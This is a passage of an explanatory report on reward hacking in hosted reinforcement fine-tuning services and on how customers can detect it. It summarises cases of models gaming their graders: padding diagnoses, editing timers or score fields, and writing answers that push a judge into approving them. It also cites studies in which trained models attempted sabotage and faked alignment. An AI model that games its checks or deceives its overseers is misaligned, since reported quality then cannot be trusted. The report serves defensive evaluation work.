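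It is unclear whether RFT jobs can run the service automatically. In its August 2026 overview of RFT, Google Cloud explains how it charges for evaluations that run "automatically during tuning", but the October reference lists the setting for them under supervised tuning, not reinforcement tuning. Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* (June 2026) describes the automatic runs as a preview feature in one US region, and its sample job uses supervised tuning. A customer who can't switch on the feature for an RFT job can still evaluate the finished model separately.

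The sample job also shows how little an automatic evaluation can prove. Its only metric is "FLUENCY", and the judge's prompt is "Evaluate this" followed by the model's answer. The prompt includes neither the question nor a reference answer, so a fluent false answer could get full marks. Even with a better prompt, the judge would be unreliable if it and the judge used in training both favored long or confident answers.

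### Running a trusted evaluation

OpenAI gives the most direct advice on detecting reward hacking. In its August 2026 page on graders, it tells customers to compare the scores a model gets from model graders with those it gets from human experts. A model that has hacked the grader will score well with the grader but poorly with the experts.

AWS's April 2026 blog post describes the same pattern. Microsoft's reference page compares only training and validation rewards. Google's overview mentions expert evaluation only as a possible part of the reward for creative writing, in which case the model would be trained on the experts' scores.

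The customer also needs expert scores for the starting model, to catch the mixed case in which real quality and exploitation grow together.

| | Grader's score | Experts' score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Trained model | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Experts scored the trained model 0.07 higher than the starting model, but the reward rose by 0.35, which means the experts confirmed only a fifth of the apparent gain. The reward and the experts' score were almost equal before training, so the gap probably comes from a change in the model's behaviour.

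None of these pages sets out a full procedure. A reasonable one has four steps:

1. Before training, set aside prompts that neither the training file nor the validation file contains.
2. Collect answers to them from the starting model and from the checkpoint being considered for release.
3. Shuffle the answers and hide which model wrote each one and what the grader gave it.
4. Ask experts to score the answers by what the customer wants from the task, without showing them the grader's prompt.

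Hiding the grader's prompt from the expert matters because the prompt may contain the flaw. In OpenAI's compliance example, the prompt gives half marks to the unsupported claim that the company encrypts data in transit. An expert who followed it would agree with the judge, and the gap between their scores would disappear without any change in the quality of the answers.

The starting model and the trained model should answer the same prompts, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose the starting model gets 60% right and the trained model gets 70% right, correcting 15% of the answers but getting wrong 5% that were right before. With 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error on the ten-point gain is about ±9 points. If each model had its own 100 prompts, the margin would be about ±13 points, and the customer could not be confident of any improvement. Scoring the 200 answers would take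 one expert ten hours at three minutes per answer.

A smaller set is enough to find a common exploit. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred training examples, and AWS suggests 100 to 200. A customer with 200 could keep 40 for the trusted evaluation. If the model exploits the grader in 10% of its answers, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one of the 40 answers will show it. With the same 40 prompts, a measured ten-point gain would have a margin of error of about ±14 points.

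The experts also have to agree with each other. OpenAI advises against RFT on tasks where experts, working independently with the same information as the model, reach different answers. Customers can check for agreement in their evaluation by having two experts score some of the same answers. If the experts disagree on 15% of them, a five-point gap between experts and grader means little.

Some tasks, such as Microsoft's arithmetic puzzle, don't need experts, because a program can check the whole answer. In August 2025 GinaLee announced a preview of Python graders for evaluations on Azure, which would allow such a check outside training. A check the model has never trained against is good evidence, but a customer who adds it to the training grader would then need another independent check.

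Azure customers can have experts score the answers in each job's linked evaluation while the job runs, without deploying a model. The prompts come from the validation file, so they are less suitable for a final estimate of quality, but they can reveal an exploit in time to stop the job.

### Which checkpoints remain available

OpenAI saves a checkpoint at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest validation reward. A flaw in the grader therefore also affects which models the customer can release. In the following example, a model learns the task for a while and then begins to exploit the grader.

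| Validation step | Answers that exploit the grader | Validation reward | True quality | Kept by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.45 | 0.45 | No |
| 2 | 0% | 0.55 | 0.55 | No |
| 3 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.57 | No |
| 4 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 5 | 40% | 0.79 | 0.39 | Yes |
| 6 | 60% | 0.86 | 0.26 | Yes |

The best model, from step 3, is gone by the end of the job, so an expert evaluation of the three remaining checkpoints could only show that step 4 is the best of those left. The rule works well when the grader is sound and the model overfits late in the job, because the validation reward then falls and the job keeps the earlier checkpoints.

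Google's default also works badly in this example. After a successful job, Google deploys the last checkpoint, which here would be the worst model in the table, to an endpoint, an address that applications can call. However, according to Google's page on checkpoints, the intermediate ones get their own endpoints as tuning progresses, and customers can test each one and choose another as the default. Google deploys RFT models this way for Gemini 3.5 Flash and for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google Cloud listed as trainable by 19 August 2026.

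In Google's sample code, the new default checkpoint has a different endpoint from the old one. If a customer changes the default on Google Cloud, an application with the old endpoint written into its code would keep calling the last checkpoint until the customer updates the endpoint too.

Microsoft's reference page gives no general rule for keeping checkpoints. Azure uses much the same system as OpenAI, so a customer should look at the list of checkpoints partway through the first job. If only three remain, a longer evaluation interval may help. For example, a 30-step job with an evaluation every ten steps produces three checkpoints, so a top-three rule would discard none. But fewer evaluations make it harder to tell when an exploit might have begun.

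On Bedrock, the customer can stop a job at a chosen checkpoint, and early stopping may end it sooner. AWS's main page doesn't cover which checkpoints customers can deploy after an early stop, so they should ask.

### Pausing a job

OpenAI's customers can pause a job at any time through the API. The platform then saves a snapshot of the model and screens it for safety, after which the customer can use it like any other fine-tuned model. A pause is a good time to run a trusted evaluation, because the customer can see the results before deciding whether to pay for more training. If the results look good, the customer can resume the job from where it paused.

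The snapshot may also preserve an early model despite OpenAI's top-three rule, since OpenAI describes the snapshot as a normal fine-tuned model. In the example above, pausing after step 3 would have let the customer test the best model before the exploit spread.

Azure automatically pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000. The pause is meant to limit spending and doesn't depend on quality, so a job that costs $3,000 won't trigger it, however badly the job has gone wrong. After a pause, the customer can deploy the most recent checkpoint or resume the job.

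The cost of the grader also affects when the job pauses. If training costs $50 per step and the grader is free, the job pauses after 100 steps. A judge that costs another $50 per step would make it pause after 50. Microsoft sets no further cost limit after the customer resumes the job, so customers should plan their own evaluations at fixed steps and set a budget for the rest of the job before restarting it.

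Google's October 2026 API reference has a method for cancelling a tuning job but none for pausing or resuming one. Google does let customers start a new job from a particular checkpoint of an earlier one, so they can get a similar result by running a short job, evaluating its checkpoints and continuing from the best one. If the customer doesn't name a checkpoint, the new job starts from the default, which is normally the last. If an exploit had already appeared by that checkpoint, starting there would carry it into the new job.

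### Content checks before release

OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 content categories. They cover harassment, hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence, instructions for illegal acts, propaganda, sensitive data and advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and some of these subjects have several categories. If a model falls below the pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories failed.

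This check would miss most reward hacking because it would catch an exploit only if the exploit also produced harmful content. For example, a model trained on OpenAI's compliance example might learn to state that the fictional company encrypts data in transit, which the policy doesn't mention. The statement could mislead a customer's security team, but it contains no hate, violence or private data, so it should pass all 13 categories. OpenAI asks customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits their use.

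OpenAI also automatically screens the training and validation files for product safety before a job starts. It does not present this screening as a check on whether the reference answers are correct.

The main RFT pages of the other three services describe no comparable check of the finished model, as of May 2026 for Azure, August for Bedrock, and August to November for Google. A check may still exist, because a provider may document content safety for its whole platform instead of for one training method. A customer with a fixed release date should ask the provider whether screening could delay or block deployment.

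OpenAI says in its August 2026 page on graders that it plans to make grader hacking easier to detect during training. Since it is retiring graders, the improvement is unlikely to reach customers of the self-serve platform.

### After OpenAI's Evals platform

OpenAI's instructions for inspecting a trained model relied on Evals. The platform automatically created an evaluation for each RFT job and added a run at every validation step, with the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's output. Customers could compare the final model with earlier ones, find the kinds of prompt it handled badly, and look for answers the grader had scored too generously.

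OpenAI also recommended Evals for testing a model grader against expert grades. Customers can still run this test with a short script on another service, but they have to store the answers and compare the scores themselves.

OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, a separate evaluation tool, and links to a migration guide. Promptfoo can rerun tests only on models that customers can still call, so it can't recreate missing records from retired ones. The models trained from o4-mini were due to shut down eight days before Evals became read-only. After the shutdown, the stored runs were the main evidence of how those models had behaved, unless customers had kept their own logs.

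A customer who didn't copy the runs in time can probably no longer check whether an old model exploited its grader. This matters if the model's answers are still in use, for example in a security questionnaire that a client has relied on. Customers who copied the runs can use the answers that the old grader overrated to test a new grader on another service before training starts.

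## Recorded cases of exploited graders, set against the advice

Among the four services' documents discussed so far, only OpenAI's May 2025 guide to model graders describes a training run where the model exploited the grader. Microsoft's April 2026 guide gives only a hypothetical example, and AWS presents the runs in its March and April posts as healthy. The other cases below come from a rival host, a tool maker and research papers, and several don't include scores for the model that exploited the grader.

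### OpenAI's medical grader

In OpenAI's example, o4-mini reads a short description of a patient and names the most likely outcome or condition in one phrase. OpenAI used 100 training cases and 100 test cases, each with a reference answer. The first grader was Python code that gave 85% of the reward for similar wording and 15% for an exact match. With this grader, the untrained model scored about 0.58 on the training cases, and the reward stayed flat during training.

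OpenAI then switched to a model judge, GPT-4.1, with a rubric that added up points:

| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
| Same wording as the reference | +0.15 |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 |
| Some words in common | +0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 |

Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points without any gain in clinical accuracy, because the model began padding its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. In one case, where the reference answer was "continue unfractionated heparin", the model also recommended starting warfarin and described how long to overlap the two drugs.

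The judge's credit for similar wording, which OpenAI blames for the rise, explains only part of it. A padded answer can't match the reference exactly, so under this rubric shared words can add at most 0.15. The rest more likely comes from the rules on synonyms and disease families. A wrong diagnosis from the right family that shares a word with the reference earns 0.50. If the model adds other diagnoses until one fits, the answer can earn 0.85, and the rubric doesn't deduct points for the extra ones.

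OpenAI had tested this judge before training by scoring some of the untrained model's answers. It used o3, another of its models, in place of medical experts to check whether better answers got higher scores. The untrained model hadn't yet been rewarded for padding, so those answers probably contained few examples of the exploit. OpenAI doesn't explain how it first noticed the exploit, but it recommends that customers keep inspecting the model's answers during training.

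OpenAI used the padded answers to help design and test the second version of the judge. Under the new prompt, the judge sorts answers into six levels of clinical closeness, which determine 90% of the score, and similar spelling determines the other 10%. The prompt still has no rule about length. If the judge keeps a padded answer at the top level, the padding lowers the score by at most 0.10. A wrong drug from the right family earns about 0.5 at most, while a list that the judge accepts as the right drug with a harmless addition earns about 0.77 before any credit for spelling. The model therefore still has an incentive to hedge, though a weaker one, and OpenAI acknowledges that some verbosity came back.

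The prompt is also inconsistent. Under its rules, an answer loses 0.05 for leaving out a key word such as "acute", but its worked example scores "pancreatitis" against "acute pancreatitis" at 0.843, without the deduction.

OpenAI then scored three sets of answers from each model on the 100 test cases, using the new judge:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini before training | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 |
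| o4-mini after training | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 |
| o3, untrained | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 |

The gain of about five points is consistent across runs, but every score comes from the judge used to train the model. OpenAI's guide also contains a second measure, apparently by accident. It prints some of the trained model's errors and a chart of scores and attributes both to the new judge, but the printed scores match the formula of the old Python grader. For example, an answer that begins with the correct "acute rheumatic fever" and continues for another 11 words gets exactly 0.85, the score the Python grader gives any inexact answer that contains all the reference words.

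On that measure the trained model did slightly worse. Exact matches fell from 24 of the 100 test answers to 20, and answers in the top two of ten score bands fell from 46 to 39. Differences this small could be chance, and exact matching is too strict for a task with many valid synonyms. Still, the only score that didn't come from the training judge shows no improvement. Medical experts could settle whether the model improved by scoring both sets of answers blind, and OpenAI calls expert review essential. The trained model also used an average of 1,820 reasoning tokens per answer, up from 424, so customers would pay more for an unconfirmed improvement.

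### Rewards that measure one quality

Fireworks, which hosts open models and also sells RFT, shows in its *Reward-Driven Summarizer* how Llama 3.1 8B responds to a series of rewards. The model's task is to summarise a document in at most 50 tokens. Fireworks gives one sample output per reward and no scores, so the example shows what each reward can produce but not how often.

The first reward gave 1 to any summary of up to 50 words and 0 to anything longer. For a news article about a fatal explosion, the trained model wrote "An explosion at an LASD training site killed 3 deputies." As written, the code would also give 1 to an empty summary.

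The second reward added ROUGE-L recall, the share of the source document's words that also appear in the summary in the same order. The model began to drop verbs and connecting words, as in "Three LASD deputies dead explosion at SEB training place". Fireworks then measured recall against a short list of key facts, which improved the content. The final reward combined this with a fluency score from GPT-2, a small, older language model.

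The final summary reads well, but it claims that the explosion "killed three deputies during explosives training". The article describes a blast at a training facility while staff were apparently handling explosives, and mentions no training exercise. The untrained model had made the same mistake, and four rounds of reward design did not fix it because neither recall nor fluency penalises invented details. Fireworks lists the "training context" as one of the summary's strengths.

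The code also counts words, while the limit is in tokens. The final summary has 36 words and, by Fireworks' count, 47 tokens. At that ratio, a 50-word summary would have about 65 tokens and exceed the limit without losing any reward.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a similar result from a study of four flawed training scenarios. Models trained on measures such as word overlap wrote summaries that scored well but were much less useful to readers. In another scenario, models had to submit code inside a structured file and learned to change a score field in the file instead of solving the task. A customer's grader should therefore never read a score from any part of the answer that the model can write.

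### Penalties that taught a model to reject

Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*, trained a very small model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, to score a CV against a job advert and mark the candidate as selected or rejected. They fine-tuned it with supervised learning on about 3,000 artificial examples, half selected and half rejected, then used GRPO on the same examples. The reward combined the decision, the accuracy of the score, the match of skills and the assessment of experience.

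In early experiments with harsh penalties, the model became far too negative. Jain and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, but they don't report the harsher values or any scores for the resulting model. They fixed it with milder penalties, a very low learning rate, a limit on drift from the supervised model and a single pass through the data. Because they changed the reward and the training settings together, it is unclear which change mattered most. A customer of a hosted service could copy the milder penalties but has much less control over the training settings.

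On 104 new examples, the final model was right 91.4% of the time, against 89.4% for the supervised model, a difference of two answers. By calculation from the published figures, each model selected 52 of the 61 qualified candidates and rejected nine. The supervised model also selected two of the 43 unqualified candidates, while the final model selected none, which accounts for the whole gain.

This is odd, because the published reward should encourage selection. Its decision component gives 2 for a correct selection, 0 for a correct rejection, −1 for a wrong selection and −2 for a wrong rejection. On that component alone, selecting a candidate has the higher expected reward whenever they are more than 20% likely to be qualified. GRPO's rescaling may be the reason. A candidate's true status is the same for all answers to a prompt, so, as with rare labels, the rescaling removes much of the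 difference between −1 and −2. Bedrock customers who want one kind of mistake to count for more should therefore add prompts where that mistake is possible.

Jain and colleagues ran the GRPO stage without an evaluation set because they considered accuracy a poor guide to this kind of training. OpenAI and Azure would have required a validation file, but the validation reward would have included the same harsh penalties and could have risen as the model rejected more candidates. Counting the candidates the model selected would have been a quicker way to spot the problem.

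### Points for looking thorough

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information to answer questions. Besides rewarding correct answers, the reward gave separate points for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for the right format. The training score settled at about 0.50, while exact matches on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to about 19.9%.

The account is inconsistent about the timing, with the problem at step 1,000 in its table and the two measures separating at step 1,302 in its text. The collapse came back after the team doubled the maximum answer length. The structure of the reward is the most likely cause, because the agent could collect the points for good behaviour whether or not its answer was right. *What Broke & Why* treats the failed fix as proof of this, but that rules out only one other explanation.

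Microsoft's April 2026 guide lists partial credit for "outcome, tool use, safety" among its defences against reward hacking, but the search agent exploited partial credit. Scoring several dimensions does prevent exploits that come from measuring only one quality, such as Fireworks' ten-word summary. Customers can prevent both kinds of exploit by awarding points for tool use and format only when the answer is correct, as in the compromise formula for OpenAI's compliance grader.

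### Judges that approve wrong answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), one model writes solutions to reasoning problems, and a second model's answers to questions about them determine the reward. Accuracy improved strongly at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the first model had learned to write solutions that got the second model to answer "Yes" even when the result was wrong. The researchers read the outputs and found formulaic reasoning with little connection to the problem. They suspect acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests.

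Giving the judge the correct answer for 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse, and so did giving it for only 1%, which would be ten reference answers for a customer with 1,000 prompts. This is only one experiment, and a different judge may need more, but customers who can't afford a reference for every prompt should still write as many as they can.

A stronger judge doesn't prevent reward hacking when the rubric (the list of criteria for a good answer) leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that strong judges preferred the trained model when they followed the rubric, but preferred the starting model when they didn't have it. The gains were mostly on criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness. Microsoft suggests GPT-4.1 for production grading and complex rubrics. That should reduce the judge's mistakes, but a rubric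 that omits accuracy or concision would still reward long, complete-looking answers. The result also supports running trusted evaluations with experts who haven't seen the grader's instructions.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a monitoring method that customers could copy. Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the current model on prompts unlike the training ones and scored each answer twice, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from a different model family. They also tracked how many criteria the training judge accepted and the stronger one rejected. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. That holds for a judge that is always too generous by the same amount. But if both judges give higher scores to longer answers, both sets of scores will rise as the answers grow, and the method will miss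 the exploit.

The defence in *Rubric Dropout* is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model doesn't keep training against the same test. A customer who writes the reward function as a program could do the same, but would need to use the same criteria for all answers to one prompt, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores from different tests. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training.

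### Code that games its own test

Models exploit code graders too, even though code is easier to check than medical advice. *RL Reward Hacking*, by the training software company Unsloth, describes a task in which gpt-oss-20B had to write fast matrix multiplication code. The model edited the timing function, called other libraries to do the work and stored results for reuse. Unsloth reports that countermeasures led to code that was actually faster, but gives no scores. Bedrock customers can train the same model. If a customer's Lambda function runs and times the model's code in the same program, the code may be able to change the timer, so the timer should run in a separate process.

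*Steering RL Training* compares defences against reward hacking on coding tasks whose tests have a known loophole, and reports cases where the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitors meant to catch it. Results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting point, so one clean run doesn't show that a grader is safe. Customers who change the data or the grader should check again.

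### Which advice would have helped

The table compares these cases with the advice in the earlier sections. "Reading answers" means looking at the model's answers during or after training. The Google Cloud column covers Google's overview, technical reference, quickstart and monitoring charts; its separate pages on reward functions and metrics may have more. The last column shows whether the charts or testing tools could have caught the problem without anyone reading the answers or collecting expert scores.

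| Case | OpenAI | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Caught automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded diagnoses (OpenAI) | Ranking test missed it; reading answers reveals it | Reading answers reveals it | Limit on length could prevent it | Chart of answer length could hint at it | Possibly |
| Ten-word summary (Fireworks) | Reading answers reveals it | Credit on several dimensions prevents it | Check for task completion prevents it | Chart of answer length could hint at it | Possibly |
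| Summary without verbs (Fireworks) | Reading answers reveals it | Reading answers reveals it | Human scores reveal it | Nothing | **No** |
| Invented training exercise (Fireworks) | Expert scores reveal it | Reading answers reveals it | Template for faithfulness could prevent it | Nothing | **No** |
| Too many rejections (Jain and colleagues) | Balanced labels did not help; reading answers reveals it | Reading answers reveals it | Fall in entropy could hint at it | Nothing | Possibly |
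| Search agent (*What Broke & Why*) | Separate scores could reveal it | Credit on several dimensions encourages it; reading answers reveals it | Human scores reveal it | Nothing | Possibly |
| Judge that answers "Yes" (*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*) | Expert scores reveal it | Reading answers reveals it | Human scores reveal it | Nothing | **No** |
| Edited timer (Unsloth) | Reading answers reveals it | Reading answers reveals it | Human scores may reveal it | Nothing | **No** |

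Much more of the advice would have helped customers detect these problems than prevent them. Detecting one requires someone to read the answers carefully, with the source or reference at hand. The invented training exercise is easy to miss without the original article, and Fireworks itself praised the summary. To catch the edited timer, the reader has to look at the code, because the reported speed would look excellent.

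OpenAI's model-grader guide also recommends a small training run to look for reward hacking before paying for a large one. This would probably have helped with the padded diagnoses, because a small run produces the kind of answers that don't appear in checks on the untrained model. Customers can add those answers to the test set for the next version of the grader, as OpenAI did.

A short pilot would have missed other cases. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, accuracy collapsed only late in training, after a long period of real improvement. *What Broke & Why* dates the search agent's decline to step 1,000 at the earliest, while the whole maths job in AWS's March post took 67 steps. Customers who follow a successful pilot with a much longer job should therefore collect trusted scores again during that job. The rule in Microsoft's fine-tuning skill for this situation is to evaluate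 checkpoints and not deploy the last one blindly.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied what a model under training understood about its tests. It showed the model a code task and a submitted solution, and asked whether there was a concrete way for that solution to pass a limited test while failing the real task. Customers with code tasks could ask a different model the same question about the highest-scoring answers from a pilot, and start by reading the ones it flags.

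### Whether exploitation spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to exploit one grader might also behave worse on unrelated tasks. Several experiments have found this effect, but most of them deliberately trained the model to cheat.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training GPT-4.1 on examples in which the model cheats for a higher reward and does only minor harm. On tasks where cheating required significant harm, the share of cases in which the model cheated then rose from 28% to 78%. A second experiment used only training tasks without any oversight, and cheating that required the model to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. In both experiments, the model often cheated even before this training.

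*Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports on a dataset called School of Reward Hacks. Some of the tests resemble the training examples, such as repeating a key phrase to earn a reward. In two others, the model can interfere with the scoring by choosing a more generous human grader or rewriting its own reward function. The researchers argue that training on harmless tricks can lead to misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

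*Investigating reward hacking*, a later study by the research group EleutherAI, is more relevant to Bedrock because it tested two models that Bedrock customers can train. EleutherAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 types they had not seen. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, both models found them in about 35% of cases. Without that instruction, gpt-oss still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. The choice of base model may therefore affect how often a model that has learned some exploits uses new ones without being asked.

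These three studies fine-tuned models on examples of cheating, so the models saw far more of it than a typical RFT job would produce. Padding a diagnosis is also milder than cheating that harms someone. The percentages above are therefore poor estimates of the risk in a customer's job.

Anthropic's study is closer to RFT because it used reinforcement learning in environments from the company's real training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning to cheat in those environments can cause serious misalignment elsewhere. According to the security company ZeroPath, the model attempted sabotage in about 12% of evaluation runs and cooperated with simulated attackers. When asked about its goals, it pretended to share its developers' aims about half the time.

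Even so, the researchers first gave the model knowledge of specific ways to cheat, through extra training documents or the prompt, which customers don't normally do. Such knowledge makes exploits much more likely to appear early, which gives training more to reinforce. A customer's prompt that describes the grader in detail could have a similar effect. The environments also tested code, where cheating is often unmistakable, whereas a model that learns to write longer explanations for a judge may have learned nothing that resembles cheating.

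None of these experiments measured the effect of an ordinary hosted job with an accidentally flawed grader, so the size of the risk for customers is unknown. OpenAI's content checks on finished models would probably miss such an effect, as they would most reward hacking. A customer who finds an exploit after training can test for the effect by giving the starting model and the trained model 20 unrelated tasks that each have an obvious shortcut. A change as large as the one in GPT-4.1 would be easy to see, because the model would take about 6 of the shortcuts before training and about 16 after.

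## Who is responsible for what today

On all four services, the customer does nearly all the work of preventing and detecting reward hacking. The providers run the training and supply tools, but none offers in its RFT documentation to check whether a high reward reflects good answers. OpenAI and AWS also tell customers in their terms and policies to evaluate the outputs themselves.

### Duties on each service

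The table shows what each provider contributes to seven duties. "Provider" means the provider does the work, "tool" means it supplies software to help the customer do it, and "advice" means it only recommends the work. "Not mentioned" means the duty doesn't appear in the RFT guides, reference pages, blog posts and tools covered in the earlier sections, though the company may handle it elsewhere, for example in a general monitoring product. The OpenAI column describes the service before it closed to RFT.

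| Duty | OpenAI | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the grader | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Testing it against bad answers | Tool | Tool | Advice | Tool |
| Watching the metrics | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Reading rollouts | Tool, due to end on 30 November 2026 | Tool | Tool, if the customer's function logs the answers | Not mentioned |
| Running a trusted evaluation | Advice | Tool, for checks written in code | Advice | Tool |
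| Deciding on release | Provider for harmful content, advice for correctness | Advice | Advice | Tool, but Google deploys the last checkpoint by default |
| Monitoring after release | Provider for abuse, quality not mentioned | Not mentioned | Provider for abuse, quality not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The provider is listed as responsible only where the concern is harmful content or abuse. OpenAI (November 2026) keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies, and AWS mentions automated abuse detection on Bedrock in its service terms of May 2026. Abuse detection, like OpenAI's content checks before release, would probably miss a tuned model that had learned to exploit its grader.

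The entry for testing differs on Bedrock because AWS asks customers to "validate reward function correctness" but leaves the method to them.

For trusted evaluation, Azure and Google can run a check other than the training grader, but the customer still has to choose one that doesn't share the grader's flaw. "Tool" is therefore not necessarily better than "advice". A customer who follows OpenAI's advice and pays experts to score 40 answers will learn more than one who runs the fluency judge in Google's sample job.

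The services differ most on release. OpenAI can block a model's release, but only for harmful content. Google Cloud (August 2026) deploys the tuned model automatically, before anyone has evaluated it, so the customer in effect decides on release when it connects an application to the model's endpoint. In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS asks customers to evaluate outputs "for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case", but this applies to all its AI services and doesn't include a test for RFT.

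### What each side can see

The provider runs the sampling, so its systems process every rollout. Customers see less, and how much depends on where the grader runs.

| Record | OpenAI | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the customer can read | Validation answers, through Evals until its shutdown | Validation answers, through the linked evaluation | Every answer the Lambda function receives, if it saves them | Every answer a Cloud Run grader receives, if it saves them |
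| Scores for individual answers | In Evals until its shutdown | In the linked evaluation | From the customer's own function | From the customer's own Cloud Run service |
| Reasoning | Token count | Token count | Depends on what the function receives | Depends on what the service receives |
| Storage period | Until deleted, with abuse logs kept for up to 30 days | None given on the RFT page | Set by the customer for its own logs | Set by the customer for its own logs |

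OpenAI customers can read only the validation answers, which makes rare exploits harder to find. In OpenAI's example job, the grader scored about 500 training answers and 20 validation answers at step 10. If 5% of the answers exploited the grader, about 25 of the training answers would be exploits, but there would be a 36% chance that none of the validation answers were. A Bedrock customer whose function saved every answer could search all 500 training answers.

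#### Reasoning text

OpenAI says that when an answer scores well, RFT reinforces the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But OpenAI (June 2026) and Microsoft (May 2026) show customers only the number of tokens in that reasoning. At step 10 of OpenAI's example job, the average training output had 3,376 tokens, of which about 3,330 were reasoning, so the customer's grader scored only a little over 1% of what the model wrote.

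OpenAI asks customers to make their tasks guess-proof. But customers who can't read the model's reasoning can check whether this has worked only by testing whether its answers are still correct on harder or reworded prompts.

The grader probably doesn't receive the reasoning either. Microsoft sends it the model's output in a format similar to a chat completions response, and those responses normally omit the reasoning of OpenAI's models. A customer therefore can't write a grading prompt that penalises a model for reasoning about how to satisfy the grader.

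On Bedrock and on Google's Cloud Run, customers can check whether their grader receives the model's reasoning by logging one complete grader input before training. If it does, they should save a sample from every training step, because the reasoning may reveal an exploit that isn't visible in the final answer.

#### How long records last

OpenAI keeps the data from fine-tuning jobs, evaluations and uploaded files until the customer deletes it, although customers can set files to expire. It doesn't list what it stores for a fine-tuning job, so it is unclear whether this includes the reasoning text. None of these three is eligible for Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps approved customers' content out of its abuse logs and limits what else it stores. So a company with that arrangement may still leave data at OpenAI when it fine-tunes a model.

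OpenAI may also hold records that customers can no longer open. In its November 2026 list of retirements, OpenAI still planned to shut down the Evals dashboard and API on the 30th, while its data page listed evaluations as stored until deleted. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the agreement's end, with exceptions for legal duties and abusive content. Customers who are leaving because RFT has closed should export their records first.

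AWS (August 2026) promises that a customer's proprietary data never leaves the AWS environment during customisation. The customer can still send data elsewhere, for example by having its Lambda function call another company's judge model. Microsoft and Google don't say on their main RFT pages how long they store data, so a customer that may need to explain a model's behaviour a year later should keep its own copies of the prompts, answers and scores.

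#### What the provider may do with the data

A provider that hosts many jobs could in principle notice patterns that no single customer would see, such as a judge model that keeps rewarding the same trick. OpenAI's agreement limits this. OpenAI may use customer content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but it needs the customer's explicit agreement to use that content to develop or improve its services. Checking one customer's job for reward hacking could count as providing the service, but studying thousands of jobs to build a better detector looks more like improving it.

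In a more specific version of the agreement, which a reseller distributes, OpenAI rules out training on customer content, except for fine-tuning and similar work solely for that customer's benefit.

In a help article, OpenAI offers cheaper use of RFT models to customers who share their training data, and up to seven free evaluation runs a week to those who share evaluations. Organisations with Zero Data Retention can't opt in.

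### Service terms

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs and for evaluating whether they are accurate and appropriate for its purpose. This includes the outputs of a tuned model. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, so customers should check the current wording.

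OpenAI warrants that its services will work largely as documented. The warranty probably wouldn't help a customer whose model had exploited its grader, because OpenAI warns in its RFT guide that models can do this. A customer would have a stronger case if the platform hadn't worked as the guide describes, for instance if it had kept the three checkpoints with the lowest validation rewards instead of the highest.

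With exceptions such as gross negligence, the agreement also limits each side's liability to what the customer paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, and excludes liability for lost profits. Suppose a company spent $5,000 on an RFT job and $7,000 on using the model. If false answers then cost it a contract worth $200,000, it could normally claim at most $12,000, and none of that could be for lost profit on the contract.

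OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, don't mention graders or the quality of tuned models. They mention fine-tuning only in the rules on copyright and similar claims, where OpenAI withdraws its protection if the customer had no right to use the fine-tuning files. By contrast, the terms make people who build GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, solely responsible for the configuration and any output based on it. RFT customers make a much deeper change, to the model itself, but the terms have no equivalent clause for them, so they have to rely on the general one.

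The terms also conflict with OpenAI's advice on where to use RFT. OpenAI's guide lists medical diagnosis among the tasks that suit RFT best, and its example of a padded grader used medical cases. But under the terms, OpenAI's services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". A hospital that followed the guide would be responsible for complying with health law as well as checking the grader.

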